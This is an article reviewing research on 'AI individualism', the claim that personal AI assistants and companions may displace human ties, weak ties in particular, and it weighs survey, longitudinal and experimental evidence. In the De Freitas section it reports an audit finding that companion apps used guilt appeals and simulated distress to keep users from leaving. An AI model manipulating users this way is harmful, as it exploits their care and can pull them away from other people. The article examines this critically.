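# Petter Bae Brandtzæg on AI individualism and the social effects of personal AI

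## Brandtzæg's research and the origins of the idea

AI individualism is a concept from media and communication research. It refers to a predicted shift in which people meet their social needs less through networks of other people and more through AI systems tailored to the individual, which supply information, practical help, emotional support and company. The Norwegian media researcher Petter Bae Brandtzæg developed the concept with his colleagues Marita Skjuve and Asbjørn Følstad, and they introduced it in 2025. They expect the shift to weaken ties to acquaintances in particular. How much of this comes true depends on whether time with an AI replaces contact with people or adds to it, and on whether a personal AI really makes its user more independent.

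Brandtzæg (often spelled Brandtzaeg in his English-language papers) is professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo and chief scientist at SINTEF Digital, a division of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, where Skjuve and Følstad also work. His university staff page lists a master's degree in psychology from 2000 and a doctorate in media and communication studies from 2012. His early research dealt with social media. In 2010 he and two colleagues wrote about people who had too many Facebook "friends" to share things comfortably, and in 2012 he published a study that followed users of social networking sites over time. By 2018 he and Følstad were working on chatbots, and in 2021 they and others published a study of the support young people felt they got from chatbots.

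The concept came out of a project called "An AI-Powered Society", which Brandtzæg led from February 2023 to December 2024 with funding from the Norwegian Media Authority. In *We All Become Partners with AI, Whether We Want to or Not*, a 2025 university news release, he told Lisbet Jaere that he started the project because he thought a report by Norway's Commission for Freedom of Expression paid too little attention to AI, especially generative AI. The report came out in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. The University of Oslo project page accordingly puts public debate first, listing political influence, media diversity and the risk that AI-generated content comes to dominate public discourse. It hardly mentions personal relationships. Yet looking back on the project in 2025, Brandtzæg said the team had wanted to know "especially how AI changes social structures and relationships".

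### Social AI, ties and support

Brandtzæg and his colleagues use the term "social AI" broadly. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI that provides information or assistance and also simulates social presence, emotional responsiveness and a continuing relationship. The definition covers Replika, which its makers promote as an AI friend, as well as Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, and general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Someone who asks ChatGPT only about spreadsheets is therefore using social AI, even if they feel no bond with it.

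To describe how such systems might affect people's relationships, the researchers borrow two older terms from sociology. Strong ties are close relationships, such as those with family and good friends, while weak ties are acquaintances, casual contacts and friends of friends. In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the American sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that weak ties matter more than strong ones for spreading information.

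Granovetter considers two people, A and B, and everyone who has a tie to at least one of them. He hypothesizes that the stronger the tie between A and B, the larger the share of these people whom both know. Suppose there are 20 such people. If A and B are close friends, they might both know a dozen of them; if they are acquaintances, perhaps two. So close friends tend to move in the same circle, and one has often already heard what the other hears.

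Granovetter illustrated this with a rumor. If a person tells it to all their close friends, and those friends do the same, many people will hear it two or three times because their circles overlap. A rumor passed between acquaintances reaches more people and travels further. He concluded that removing an average weak tie would disrupt the flow of information more than removing an average strong one. Granovetter (1983) later restated the point in terms of bridges between groups. A person's acquaintance has close friends whom that person does not know, and the weak tie between the two may be the only connection between their groups of friends.

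Both kinds of ties make up a person's social capital, the resources they can draw on through their relationships, such as a job tip or a neighbor who will feed the cat. Most social capital depends on reciprocity, because people help those who have helped them or might help them later.

Social support theory, which Skjuve and colleagues also draw on, sorts what people get from one another into four kinds:

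- Emotional support is comfort, sympathy and reassurance.
- Informational support is facts and advice.
- Appraisal support is feedback that helps someone judge their own situation or performance.
- Instrumental support is practical help, such as money, time or labor.

The researchers apply all four types of support to AI. The first three fit most clearly, since comfort, advice and feedback can all be given in conversation. Instrumental support fits only in part, because an AI can write a letter to a landlord but can't help with physical tasks such as carrying a sofa.

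### Networked individualism

The name "AI individualism" deliberately echoes "networked individualism", the sociologist Barry Wellman's account of how the internet and earlier technologies changed community. In *Physical Place and Cyberplace*, Wellman (2001) described a movement through several forms of community that differ in what connects to what.

In the oldest form of community, which Wellman called door-to-door, people dealt mostly with those they could walk to. Neighbors knew one another and one another's relatives, and each belonged to the group more or less as a whole person. Faster transport and the telephone then made place-to-place community possible. A household could keep up with relatives and friends in other towns while having little to do with the people in between, but the connection still ran from one home or office to another. With mobile phones and portable computers,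 community became person-to-person, because a call now reaches a person wherever they are. Wellman added "role-to-role", since many of these connections involve only one side of someone's life, such as their job or a hobby.

Each person therefore builds their own network. One contact is good for advice about children, another for work, a third for company, and these people may never meet. No single group controls access to help, so a person who gets nothing from one circle can try another. Support is also less certain, because no group is obliged to look after anyone and it is harder to find one that will. Wellman dated this change to the 1960s and held that the internet reflected it and sped it up.

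Wellman also did not think that community was disappearing. "We find community in networks, not groups," he wrote, and on this view people who look for community only in neighborhoods and clubs will miss most of it. In lecture slides from 2012, he still disputed the claim that community is shrinking, which he associated with the political scientist Robert Putnam. The same point applies when his theory is extended to AI. A fall in one kind of contact is not by itself evidence of a fall in contact overall, because people may have moved that contact elsewhere.

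Wellman (2002) presented the theory to computer scientists in *Designing the Internet for a Networked Society*, published in *Communications of the ACM*. Brandtzæg and his colleagues published their extension of it in the same magazine 24 years later. One large difference between the two is that Wellman's individuals, however freely they choose their contacts, are choosing people, who have needs of their own and are sometimes busy.

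### From AI friends to AI individualism

That difference had already come up in interviews that Brandtzæg's team carried out two years before ChatGPT. For *My AI Friend* (2022), Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad interviewed 19 Replika users to find out what people mean when they call a chatbot a friend. The interviews took place over video between December 2020 and January 2021 and lasted about 20 minutes each. The team had recruited the users for a longer study through online communities, mainly on Facebook and Reddit, and chose these 19 because all had said that they considered Replika a friend. Twelve were men, six were women and one was non-binary. Nine had a human partner, and five had ended the friendship with Replika by the time of the interview.

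The interviewers first asked each participant to think of a human friend and say what that friendship meant to them. They then asked how the participant's friendship with the chatbot Replika compared, and whether it was voluntary, long-lasting and reciprocal. The researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into four themes: reciprocity, trust, similarity and availability.

Most participants described the friendship as reciprocal, speaking of "us" and "each other" and saying that both sides cared. But most also said that it revolved around them, as Replika always talked about whatever they wanted and had nobody else. Some enjoyed this, while others felt guilty or found the chatbot's compliance unappealing. One called it "ultimately subservient to you".

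Participants' friendships with Replika were strongest on trust and availability. Most said that they could tell it things without holding back and that it was there at any hour, whereas human friends had their own lives. Nearly everyone mentioned similarity, which was the weak point. Replika had no experiences to share, forgot earlier conversations and could not always follow the current one. The forgetting reflects the limits of the 2020 software, which ran on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, more than AI friends in general. A few participants rated the friendship as equal to a human one. Another called it "friendship lite", a good addition that did not necessarily replace human friends but was far better than having none. This person felt that practice with Replika had made them better with people.

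Brandtzaeg and colleagues concluded that this was a new, "personalized" kind of friendship, built around the user's needs, rather than an illusion or a copy of human friendship. They presented it as a continuation of what Wellman had described, and added that it need not mean isolation. Much of the later theory appears here in outline. The interviews could not show what happened to the participants' other relationships. Everyone in the sample already thought of Replika as a friend, there was no comparison group, and the researchers did not measure participants' time with other people. They acknowledged that little was known about how these friendships would affect human friendship. They also warned that users might trust a chatbot too much or grow too attached to it, that habits formed with it might carry over into dealings with people, and that commercial motives often shape such products.

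Over the next two years, Brandtzæg's public remarks mixed benefits with warnings as before, usually putting the benefits first. In the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute's *Can you be friends with Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), an interview with a Swiss think tank, he said that he had no AI friend himself but had tried several companions over seven years. He praised them for being patient, always available and able to make users feel unjudged. He believed an AI friend "can be very important and valuable for many people", but in the same answer he warned that relying on such friends too much could weaken social skills and the capacity for deep human connection, and he raised the need for social capital. The institute's *Petter Bae Brandtzaeg* (2024) took its headline from his statement that AI "saves" many lonely people, and reported his view that chatbots can help people with social phobias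 get on better with others. It closed with his warning that an overly self-centered approach to AI could endanger social capital.

Over the following two years, Brandtzæg shifted his emphasis from the benefits of AI towards its risks, though he had discussed both from the start. The 2025 news release opens with his view that AI weakens people's judgment, but he also said in it that AI can enhance personal autonomy, before adding that it may weaken community ties. By August 2026, in the essay *No, Zuckerberg, the Future Is Not Just for Individuals*, he was asking how AI could strengthen schools and local communities instead of encouraging people to retreat into private systems of assistance.

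The theory took shape in four publications in 2025 and 2026. Brandtzæg, Skjuve and Følstad introduced the term in *AI Individualism* (2025), a chapter in an Oxford University Press collection on AI in society, where they compared it with networked individualism and suggested that weak ties were most at risk. In *Emerging AI individualism* (2025), they used it to interpret the answers of 166 Norwegian high school students. In an article also titled *AI Individualism*, in the April 2026 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad (2026) proposed a remedy, "hybrid social design", which would combine human and AI relationships responsibly. In a study published in July 2026, Skjuve, Larsen and three colleagues, including Brandtzæg and Følstad, asked 169 people who had customized an AI for themselves what they thought they had gained by it.

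## The claim that personal AI will weaken human ties

The central claim of AI individualism is that a technology that helps people one at a time can weaken the networks between them, even if nobody intends it. Brandtzæg gives the reasoning most directly in his August 2026 essay for Tech Policy Press. He begins by describing social AI as available at any hour, adapted to the individual, and rarely making demands of its own. People are less convenient, since a neighbor may be asleep when a question comes up, and a colleague who helps this month may want a favor next month.

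Brandtzæg argues that for many everyday purposes, a chatbot can now take over from "a neighbor, colleague or friend of a friend". He says little about what happens next, but the reasoning seems to be as follows. People will often choose an instant, private answer over sending a slightly awkward message to an acquaintance. Each such choice is sensible and does almost no harm by itself. But acquaintances need reasons to get in touch, and asking for help is a common one. If people stop asking, some of these ties lapse, and people lose the news they got from other social circles and the mild sense of obligation that makes someone return a favor. The neighbor who is never asked also loses something, because helping would have made it easier to ask for help later.

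Some evidence supports the middle of this chain. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks. Participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. Brandtzæg's larger concern is what happens if a whole population turns to AI instead of other people. People who rely on private AI agents, he writes, "may gradually stop creating the connective tissue from which societies are made".

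### A newcomer in three kinds of community

Suppose a woman moves to a town where she knows almost nobody. She needs a doctor, advice on finding work, and some comfort for her homesickness.

In what Wellman called door-to-door community, she turns to whichever group takes her in, perhaps her husband's relatives or a congregation. The same few people recommend a doctor, mention her to an employer and sit with her on a bad evening. In return, they expect her to turn up, help out and respect the group's customs. If they don't like her, she has few other people to turn to.

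Under networked individualism, she takes different parts of the problem to different people. She asks about doctors in an online neighborhood group. A former classmate introduces her to someone who knows which local firms are hiring, and she calls an old friend in another city when she feels low. These people don't know one another. She owes each of them a little, and if one doesn't help, she can try someone else.

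Under AI individualism, she takes all three problems to the same chatbot. It lists nearby practices and explains how to register, improves her résumé and rehearses an interview with her, and reassures her at two in the morning. Its résumé advice may well be better than the classmate's would have been, but she has met nobody. The classmate's contact has never heard of her, so can't think of her when a job comes up, and no one in the neighborhood group will ask her for a recommendation next year.

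The example also helps to explain why the researchers expect weak ties to suffer most. According to *AI Individualism*, their 2025 chapter, networked individualism is generally thought to have made strong ties less important, whereas social AI may partly substitute for weak ones. The internet made it easier to reach people outside the family and the neighborhood, so the newcomer could rely less on close relations and more on acquaintances. A chatbot can give her some of the help she would have sought from those acquaintances. She wants the name of a good doctor from the neighborhood group, and it hardly matters to her who supplies it. But she wants to talk to her old friend partly because of the years they have shared, which a chatbot can't offer.

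There are reasons to doubt that the damage would fall mainly on weak ties. A chatbot can provide a great deal of general information, but it may not have the local news an acquaintance might pass on, such as that an accountant at a firm across town is about to retire. Weak ties are hardest to replace for this kind of news, and the chapter's claim is only that AI may replace them "in part".

Personal AI may also weaken close relationships. The Forskning.no article *For noen blir KI en bestevenn eller kjæreste. Forskere advarer* ("For some, AI becomes a best friend or partner. Researchers warn", 2026) reports that the 50 Replika users Skjuve interviewed spoke of the chatbot as if it were a person. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults with AI partners, one participant said that talking to her AI companion had made her less interested in talking to her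 boyfriend. The weak-tie prediction therefore seems to fit general assistants, which mostly give information and advice, better than companion apps.

The categories of strong and weak ties are also less stable than the prediction implies. In his essay, Brandtzæg counts the neighborhood among the strong ties that the internet loosened, but counts the neighbor among the weak ties that AI may replace. Both can be true, because many people once relied on their neighbors every day and now only greet them in passing. A researcher testing the prediction therefore can't sort ties by labels such as "neighbor" and has to ask how close each relationship is.

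### The three dimensions of AI individualism

The newcomer's chatbot could serve her reasonably well without adjustment. But the theory is about AI that users make their own, and Skjuve and colleagues divide this into three dimensions.

Co-creation means the user and the AI jointly develop a way of interacting, including the AI's personality and a shared style of communication. Sometimes the user invites the AI to contribute, as when one participant asked it whether it wanted a name. More often the user writes an instruction, sees how the AI behaves and revises the instruction.

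The second dimension, tailored interaction and perceived autonomy, covers people's wish for a system that fits their tasks, moods and habits, and the feeling of control they get from shaping it. The researchers call this autonomy "perceived" because the provider still limits what users can change.

The remaining dimension is support and companionship. People turn to AI for comfort, encouragement and clarity, and sometimes to be held accountable, for example by being scolded for unfinished work. They may design it to seem warm or honest so that they feel safe with it, although the warmth is simulated.

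Skjuve and colleagues suggest that these dimensions reinforce one another. Adjusting an AI makes its responses fit the user better, which makes it a more attractive source of support, and wanting more support gives the user a reason to adjust it again. If they are right, the argument about displacement becomes stronger over time. A new acquaintance has to learn everything about the newcomer from the beginning, while her chatbot already has details of her job search and homesickness, so the difference in effort grows with each month of use.

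The cycle doesn't always run to the end, though. Some participants tailored their AI as actively as anyone, but made it colder and more like a tool to avoid companionship. The researchers acknowledge that the theory needs further work to account for such differences.

### AI capital and hybrid social design

Brandtzæg and his colleagues call what people get from personal AI "AI capital". In his essay he describes it as resources "supplied on demand by privately owned systems rather than developed through human reciprocity". It can provide much of what social capital does, such as a doctor's name, career advice or reassurance, and he grants that it may be faster and more convenient.

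Social capital builds up between people. If a colleague helps the newcomer with an application, the newcomer gets advice and the colleague gains some claim on her help later. Each can also introduce the other to friends. With AI capital, only the user accumulates anything. The chatbot may become more useful as it learns her preferences, but nobody else gains a claim on her help or meets anyone through her.

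A relationship with a personal AI also depends on a company's decisions, so unlike human friendships, many can end on the same day because of a product update. The Norwegian Board of Technology, which advises on the effects of new technology, gives the example of users who protested in 2025 when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and older versions became unavailable. Some said they had lost a friend or a therapist.

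A loneliness researcher writing in Fortune (2026) objects to treating social connection as a resource, arguing that a fulfilling social life depends as much on what people do for others as on what others do for them. This counts against the word "capital", but it strengthens the worry behind it, because the newcomer could get every kind of help she needs from AI and still have nobody to help. In *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (Laine Perfas, 2026), the psychologist Anat Perry says that a good friend sometimes tells a person to get out of bed, or that they owe someone an apology. People dislike hearing it, she says, but it is how they grow socially and morally. An AI that always takes the user's side doesn't give them this criticism. Some of the customizers in the study by Skjuve and colleagues had noticed the problem and told their AI to disagree with them more, though a user who asks for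 criticism can also switch it off.

*AI Individualism*, a 2026 article by Brandtzæg and his colleagues, proposes hybrid social design, a responsible blend of human and AI relationships, rather than advising people to avoid social AI. The newcomer's chatbot, for example, might list nearby medical practices and then suggest that she ask her colleagues which doctor they like. It might help her write to the former classmate as well as improve her résumé. In his 2024 interview with the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute, Brandtzæg had already called for more AI that serves communities and collective benefits. Both proposals imply that the loss of ties is avoidable and depends partly on how companies build their products. However, a chatbot that sends people elsewhere is slower to use, and it's not obvious that users would choose it or that companies would want them to.

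### What the researchers predict and what they have observed

In their 2025 chapter, the researchers predict a shift from people to social AI, but they are more cautious about its consequences. They write that the shift "may" change social structures and "may potentially" make weak ties less important.

In the 2026 essay, Brandtzæg is more confident about the present. He says that the beginnings of the shift are already visible and that people increasingly turn to chatbots for advice and companionship. But he too writes that AI "may" reduce the need for weak ties.

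The team's findings so far are narrower. *Emerging AI individualism* reported that most of the Norwegian students did not yet use social AI regularly, but the regular users described getting both tailored help and emotional support. In the customization study, 89% of participants used their AI mainly for practical matters such as writing, coding or generating ideas. Skjuve and colleagues state that they did not directly examine whether customization affects reliance on other people. The two studies give evidence that some people value an AI that adapts to them, but neither measured whether those people then saw less of their acquaintances, which is the claim that makes the argument a theory about society.

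These distinctions can easily get lost as the concept spreads. In 2025, the Norwegian Board of Technology described AI individualism as a term for how chatbots "are beginning to replace" functions that once belonged to human interaction. It added more cautiously that personalized AI "may" turn people into what the researchers call "super-individualists".

### AI company as a supplement

Other researchers start with people who already have too little human contact. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School has developed this approach in the most detail. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) define loneliness as a gap between the social connection a person has and the connection they want. Lonely people may turn to an app for company if no one is available. The researchers argue that loneliness is relieved mainly by "feeling heard", the sense that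 someone has understood and has listened with attention, empathy and respect. A chatbot can produce that experience even though it feels nothing.

They also make a practical case for AI companions. Human programs against loneliness can work. In one that they cite, trained callers phoned participants two to five times a week for about ten minutes. But such programs are hard to expand because they need enough callers. Most companion apps offer basic conversation for free and can reach people who live in remote areas or have limited mobility. In the team's own experiments, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness in the short term.

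Relieving someone's loneliness does not necessarily improve their relationships, so the argument that AI adds to human ties needs a further step. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, finds a possible one in attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. An attachment figure acts as a "safe haven", someone to turn to for comfort in distress, and as a "secure base", whose dependable support gives a person the confidence to explore. A toddler who knows that a parent is nearby, for example, will wander further across the playground. If an AI companion can be a secure base, its users should become more willing to approach other people. The newcomer might practice her introduction with the chatbot before knocking on a neighbor's door. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), though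 largely about long-term risks, also accepts that rehearsing a difficult conversation with AI can make someone more confident in the real one.

Many users describe their experience in similar terms. One user quoted in *Digital Companionship* (2025) called the relationship with AI "more like a complement than a competition", and nearly all the Replika users in that study said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) describes a related idea, the social compensation hypothesis, that people with small networks turn to chatbots to meet needs their networks don't. Under this hypothesis, people's networks are already small when they turn to chatbots, so finding that heavy users have few friends would not show that AI had made them lose any.

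Brandtzæg accepts much of this. He writes that an always-available agent can be "a lifeline" for people who are isolated, overworked or geographically stranded, and he has long said that chatbots can help people with social phobia. But De Freitas and colleagues ask whether a person feels less lonely, while Brandtzæg asks what happens to the ties between people. The newcomer might feel much better after a month with her chatbot and still know nobody in town. Brandtzæg argues that what helps an individual does not necessarily sustain a society.

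The two positions conflict over what a lonely person does once AI has relieved her loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues note that loneliness pushes people to seek out others, so relieving it may also remove the push and leave her at home. De Freitas calls this explanation social satiation. The secure-base account predicts that the same relief will give her the confidence to go out. Neither argument shows which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between someone who is shy and someone who is busy.

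De Freitas calls the evidence for the secure base the most tentative part of his account and says researchers urgently need to study whether AI companions substitute for human company. Brandtzæg assumes that social AI rarely makes demands, but De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms that found all five used emotional pressure when users tried to leave. One companion's message read, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Such messages appeal to the user's wish to look after someone. De Freitas suggests that people may give the AI some of the care they would otherwise have given other people, a route to substitution that Brandtzæg's argument leaves out. He adds that older people who have lost family or pets may be especially vulnerable, as may adolescents.

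Researchers can test this. If De Freitas is right, guilt about leaving an AI and a sense of responsibility for it should help explain why some users withdraw from other people, even after accounting for how much comfort those users seek from the AI. His view also suggests a different remedy from hybrid social design. De Freitas would keep the features that make AI companions comforting but remove simulated distress and guilt appeals, so that users can leave freely. Brandtzæg and his colleagues also want the AI to help users connect with other people.

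### Özerim on individualism and collectivism

Brandtzæg and De Freitas focus mainly on relationships between individuals, while Mehmet Gökay Özerim, of Yaşar University in Turkey, is more interested in groups. In *AIndividualism and Algorithmic Collectivism* (2026), Özerim argues that AI changes how the individual and the collective exist together and produces new forms of both, rather than simply moving society from the collective toward the individual.

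Özerim's term "AIndividualism" resembles Brandtzæg's "AI individualism" but has different roots. It refers to a highly personalized kind of autonomy that algorithms produce by continually collecting data about a person and adjusting what they offer. "Algorithmic Collectivism" refers to the shared identities and coordinated action that develop on digital platforms under the guidance of algorithms. Özerim draws on Charles Taylor, who described a modern ideal of freedom in which individuals decide for themselves what matters to them. He also draws on Gilles Deleuze's account of "societies of control", in which power works less through closed institutions such as the school and the factory and more through constant monitoring and adjustment. Özerim combines these ideas into what he regards as the central paradox of digital life, that technology gives individuals more power while aligning them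 through shared systems.

Suppose ten thousand newcomers in different towns ask the same assistant how to write a résumé. Each gets a tailored answer and feels the result is their own, yet the résumés begin to look alike. An algorithm might also bring some of them together in an online campaign about housing costs, where they would act collectively although few had ever met.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes a similar process in more worrying terms. As AI companions make up a larger share of people's relationships, people influence one another less. If the companions are all alike, they may nudge their users toward the same views. They could also weaken the social pressure that changes norms, so a society's values may stop changing. The newcomer's weak ties, her classmate and the strangers in her neighborhood group, know different things because they lead different lives.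 If she and her neighbors all replace such contacts with chatbots that run on the same model, they will get their information from one source instead of many.

Özerim disagrees with Brandtzæg about what is happening to community. The 2025 chapter suggests that social connections may become more individualized and less community-based, as if one grew at the expense of the other. Özerim argues that both can grow, so a fall in the number of people's acquaintances would not show that collective life had shrunk. Wellman made a similar argument about neighborhoods. But an algorithmic collective may not replace what Brandtzæg fears losing, since its members need not know one another or have any obligations to one another. Özerim sees both opportunities and dangers in these new forms of collective, and concludes that societies should sustain both the individual and the collective. His argument is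 conceptual. To test it, researchers would have to measure people's sense of belonging and how much they act together, as well as count their contacts.

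## Whether AI replaces human contact or adds to it

If AI displaces human contact, people should spend less time with others as they use it more. If it supplements contact, that time should hold steady, or grow as users gain confidence or finish their work sooner. Users could feel less lonely in either case, so measuring loneliness alone can't show which is happening. The effect also depends on what AI use replaces, since an hour with a chatbot doesn't reduce time with others if the user would otherwise have spent it watching television.

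### What young Norwegians reported

In 2025 or earlier, Brandtzæg and his colleagues surveyed 166 Norwegian upper secondary students for *Emerging AI individualism*, with open-ended questions about their use of AI. The minority who used social AI regularly valued it for entertainment, creative inspiration, help and emotional support, and some used it when making personal decisions.

The 2025 University of Oslo news release includes comments from two of the students. One liked ChatGPT and My AI because they "go straight to the point", which saved searching in books or online. That use replaced no human contact. The other could open up to ChatGPT about difficult things and get comfort and advice, and might otherwise have talked to a friend, or to nobody. Students also named risks, including misinformation, loss of privacy, and emotional overdependence that could harm social connections.

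In a separate blind test that Skjuve and others published in 2025, participants compared a chatbot's answers to mental health questions with a professional's. More than half preferred the chatbot's, fewer than 20% the professional's, and about 30% chose both. A related study, *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, had 123 young people and 31 health professionals judge pairs of answers without knowing which came from ChatGPT. According to SINTEF, the young people found ChatGPT's answers more useful and relevant, and the professionals were satisfied with them too.

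Neither the questionnaire nor the blind test tracked how often participants saw other people or included a comparison group without AI. A human answer is social only because the reader knows a person wrote it, and the blind test also hid that. A young person who uses a chatbot may not be giving up contact with anyone. In Science Norway's *Young people prefer AI when they have questions about mental health*, Skjuve points out that approaching a trusted person can be embarrassing, and that Norway is short of psychologists and, in many areas, school nurses.

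### How many people use AI socially

The Norwegian questionnaire is too small to give a national figure, but larger American surveys suggest that social use is now common. Laine Perfas cites a 2026 finding that more than a quarter of US adults, and nearly 40% of those under 50, use chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. The Rithm Project surveyed 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24 for a March 2026 report. According to KQ2, 15% were in relationships with AI characters, but the researchers concluded that AI was already reshaping the real-life relationships of about 45%. Of those surveyed, 53% said they set clear boundaries with AI.

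Records of conversations suggest less social use than surveys do. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages dealt with relationships or personal reflection, compared with 28.8% for practical guidance and 24.4% for information-seeking. The figures are compatible, because someone who asks about a breakup once a month counts as a social user in a survey but contributes very few of the messages. The practical messages may matter more for the prediction about weak ties, since they include many questions people might once have asked an acquaintance.

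### Experiments that give people a chatbot

The best evidence for the supplement view comes from experiments on loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues measured how lonely participants felt before and after a single session with an AI companion. Other participants talked to a person, watched online videos or did nothing. The AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than watching videos. They also ran a seven-day experiment with a control group. In another experiment, they asked about loneliness only after the session, in case asking beforehand had influenced the answers, and still found the effect.

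These experiments suggest that the comfort is real, but they did not test whether participants then sought out other people. A chatbot that comforts as well as a person does could reduce users' desire for company (social satiation), or it could just as easily give them the confidence to seek it (a secure base).

Two other studies come closer to measuring human relationships. De Freitas describes a six-week program after which participants felt less lonely and more connected to their university than a group that received nothing. This is promising, but feeling connected to a university doesn't show how many friends someone has. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play games, and found no significant overall effect on their relationships after three weeks. Participants who came to see the chatbot as more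 humanlike reported that it had affected their dealings with people more. But that is their own impression, and people who crave company may be quicker to see a chatbot as human.

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI carried out a larger trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could compare ways of using one but couldn't measure the effect of using one at all.

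The random assignment made little difference. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, both voice groups were slightly less lonely than the text group, with coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one. People assigned to personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything (0.03). The engaging-voice group socialized a little more than the text group, but the difference was not statistically significant. These estimates don't perfectly isolate the effect of assignment, because they adjust for time spent and the voice groups chose to talk for longer.

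In the trial's better-known result, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier (0.03) and socialized less (−0.05) at the end of the four weeks, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting level. Brandtzæg relies on findings of this kind in his Tech Policy Press essay, where he correctly writes that intensive use "has been associated with" these outcomes. But the researchers did not assign those participants to use ChatGPT for longer. Someone whose closest friend was away that month would have had fewer people to see and more time for ChatGPT, and in the data this would have looked the same as ChatGPT replacing human contact.

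### Whether loneliness comes first

The same difficulty affects the Stanford study that Brandtzæg cites next. *The Rise of AI Companions* surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users (−0.48), after adjustment for how intensively they used it. People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use it for companionship.

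Brandtzæg takes this as a sign that chatbots may worsen loneliness among vulnerable users with small networks. The study only partly supports this, because it surveyed people once and, as the researchers acknowledge, low well-being may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots. They also found no evidence that the link between companionship use and well-being depended on the size of a person's network.

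Network size did matter to the link between intensity of use and well-being. Intensive use went with higher well-being overall, and the researchers' model implies that this link was strongest among people with small networks. The coefficient is about 0.36 for someone whose network is one standard deviation below average and 0.14 for someone whose network is one standard deviation above. This is hard to reconcile with Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which reports that intense use among people with small networks went with poor well-being. The researchers interpret the result as a possible sign that heavy chatbot use weakens the benefits of human relationships. A single survey can't show which interpretation is right.

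*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Aalto University and presented at the CHI conference in April 2026, followed people over time through their Reddit posts. It compared 1,984 users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep" with similar users who discussed general chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all. The posts covered the year before and the year after each person's first appearance in a Replika forum.

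Afterwards, the share of posts expressing loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points more among Replika users than among the comparison groups, depending on the group, and the share containing suicidal language rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points more. The study also reports relative differences, such as 91% more loneliness language than among users of general chatbots, which look much larger because few posts contain such language. Replika users also wrote more about other people. They replied to others less often, relative to their own posts, than the chatbot and voice-assistant groups did, but this change did not appear in the comparison with people who discussed no AI.

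The researchers compared each group with its own past, which ruled out that Replika users had simply always been lonelier. They could not rule out that a misfortune around the time people joined had made them lonelier. One of the 18 AI companion users they interviewed had lost a partner and chose a chatbot character who resembled her. A loss like that could lead someone to Replika and make their posts lonelier in the same month, even if the app did no harm.

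In Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says that AI companions make human relationships seem more demanding and that "over time, people stop reaching out". Some interviewees described withdrawing from others, while some found the chatbot useful for practicing social situations. But the Reddit analysis measured what people wrote online, so it can't show whether they had stopped contacting their friends.

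Folk and Dunn tested whether loneliness leads people to use chatbots and whether chatbot use makes people lonelier in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. People who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more for social purposes. People who increased their chatbot use also became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. The analysis, which the researchers call exploratory, suggests that loneliness drives people to AI but leaves open how much AI adds to loneliness.

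Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed Character.AI users for about a year and make a stronger claim for displacement. At the follow-up, people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, with coefficients from −0.14 to −0.17 for intensity, companionship and self-disclosure. But the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen since the first or whether these people had always spent less time with others. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned, mostly because many had left the survey platform.

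One result from the same study is less open to this objection. People who used chatbots intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, even after adjusting for their earlier companionship use. If that pattern holds for general assistants, people who begin with practical questions may later use them for companionship too.

### Taking AI away

The clearest test so far is an experiment that Zhao and colleagues ran from May to July 2026. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for violations. Most participants (84%) used AI most often for productivity.

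Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks had more in-person interactions (by 0.18 standard deviations) and became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations). In daily reports, they also interacted with more people, and the gap widened over the two weeks. The effects are small, but because people were randomly assigned to the groups, loneliness beforehand can't explain them. The results also count against the idea that AI gives people more time for one another by speeding up their work, since people without AI socialized more and the researchers found no significant change in how long they worked.

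Two weeks after the experiment, the abstainers were still less lonely than the other group. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer also had a larger drop in loneliness, but how many minutes they used it each day made no difference. This fits the theory's idea that reliance builds up over time, although early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

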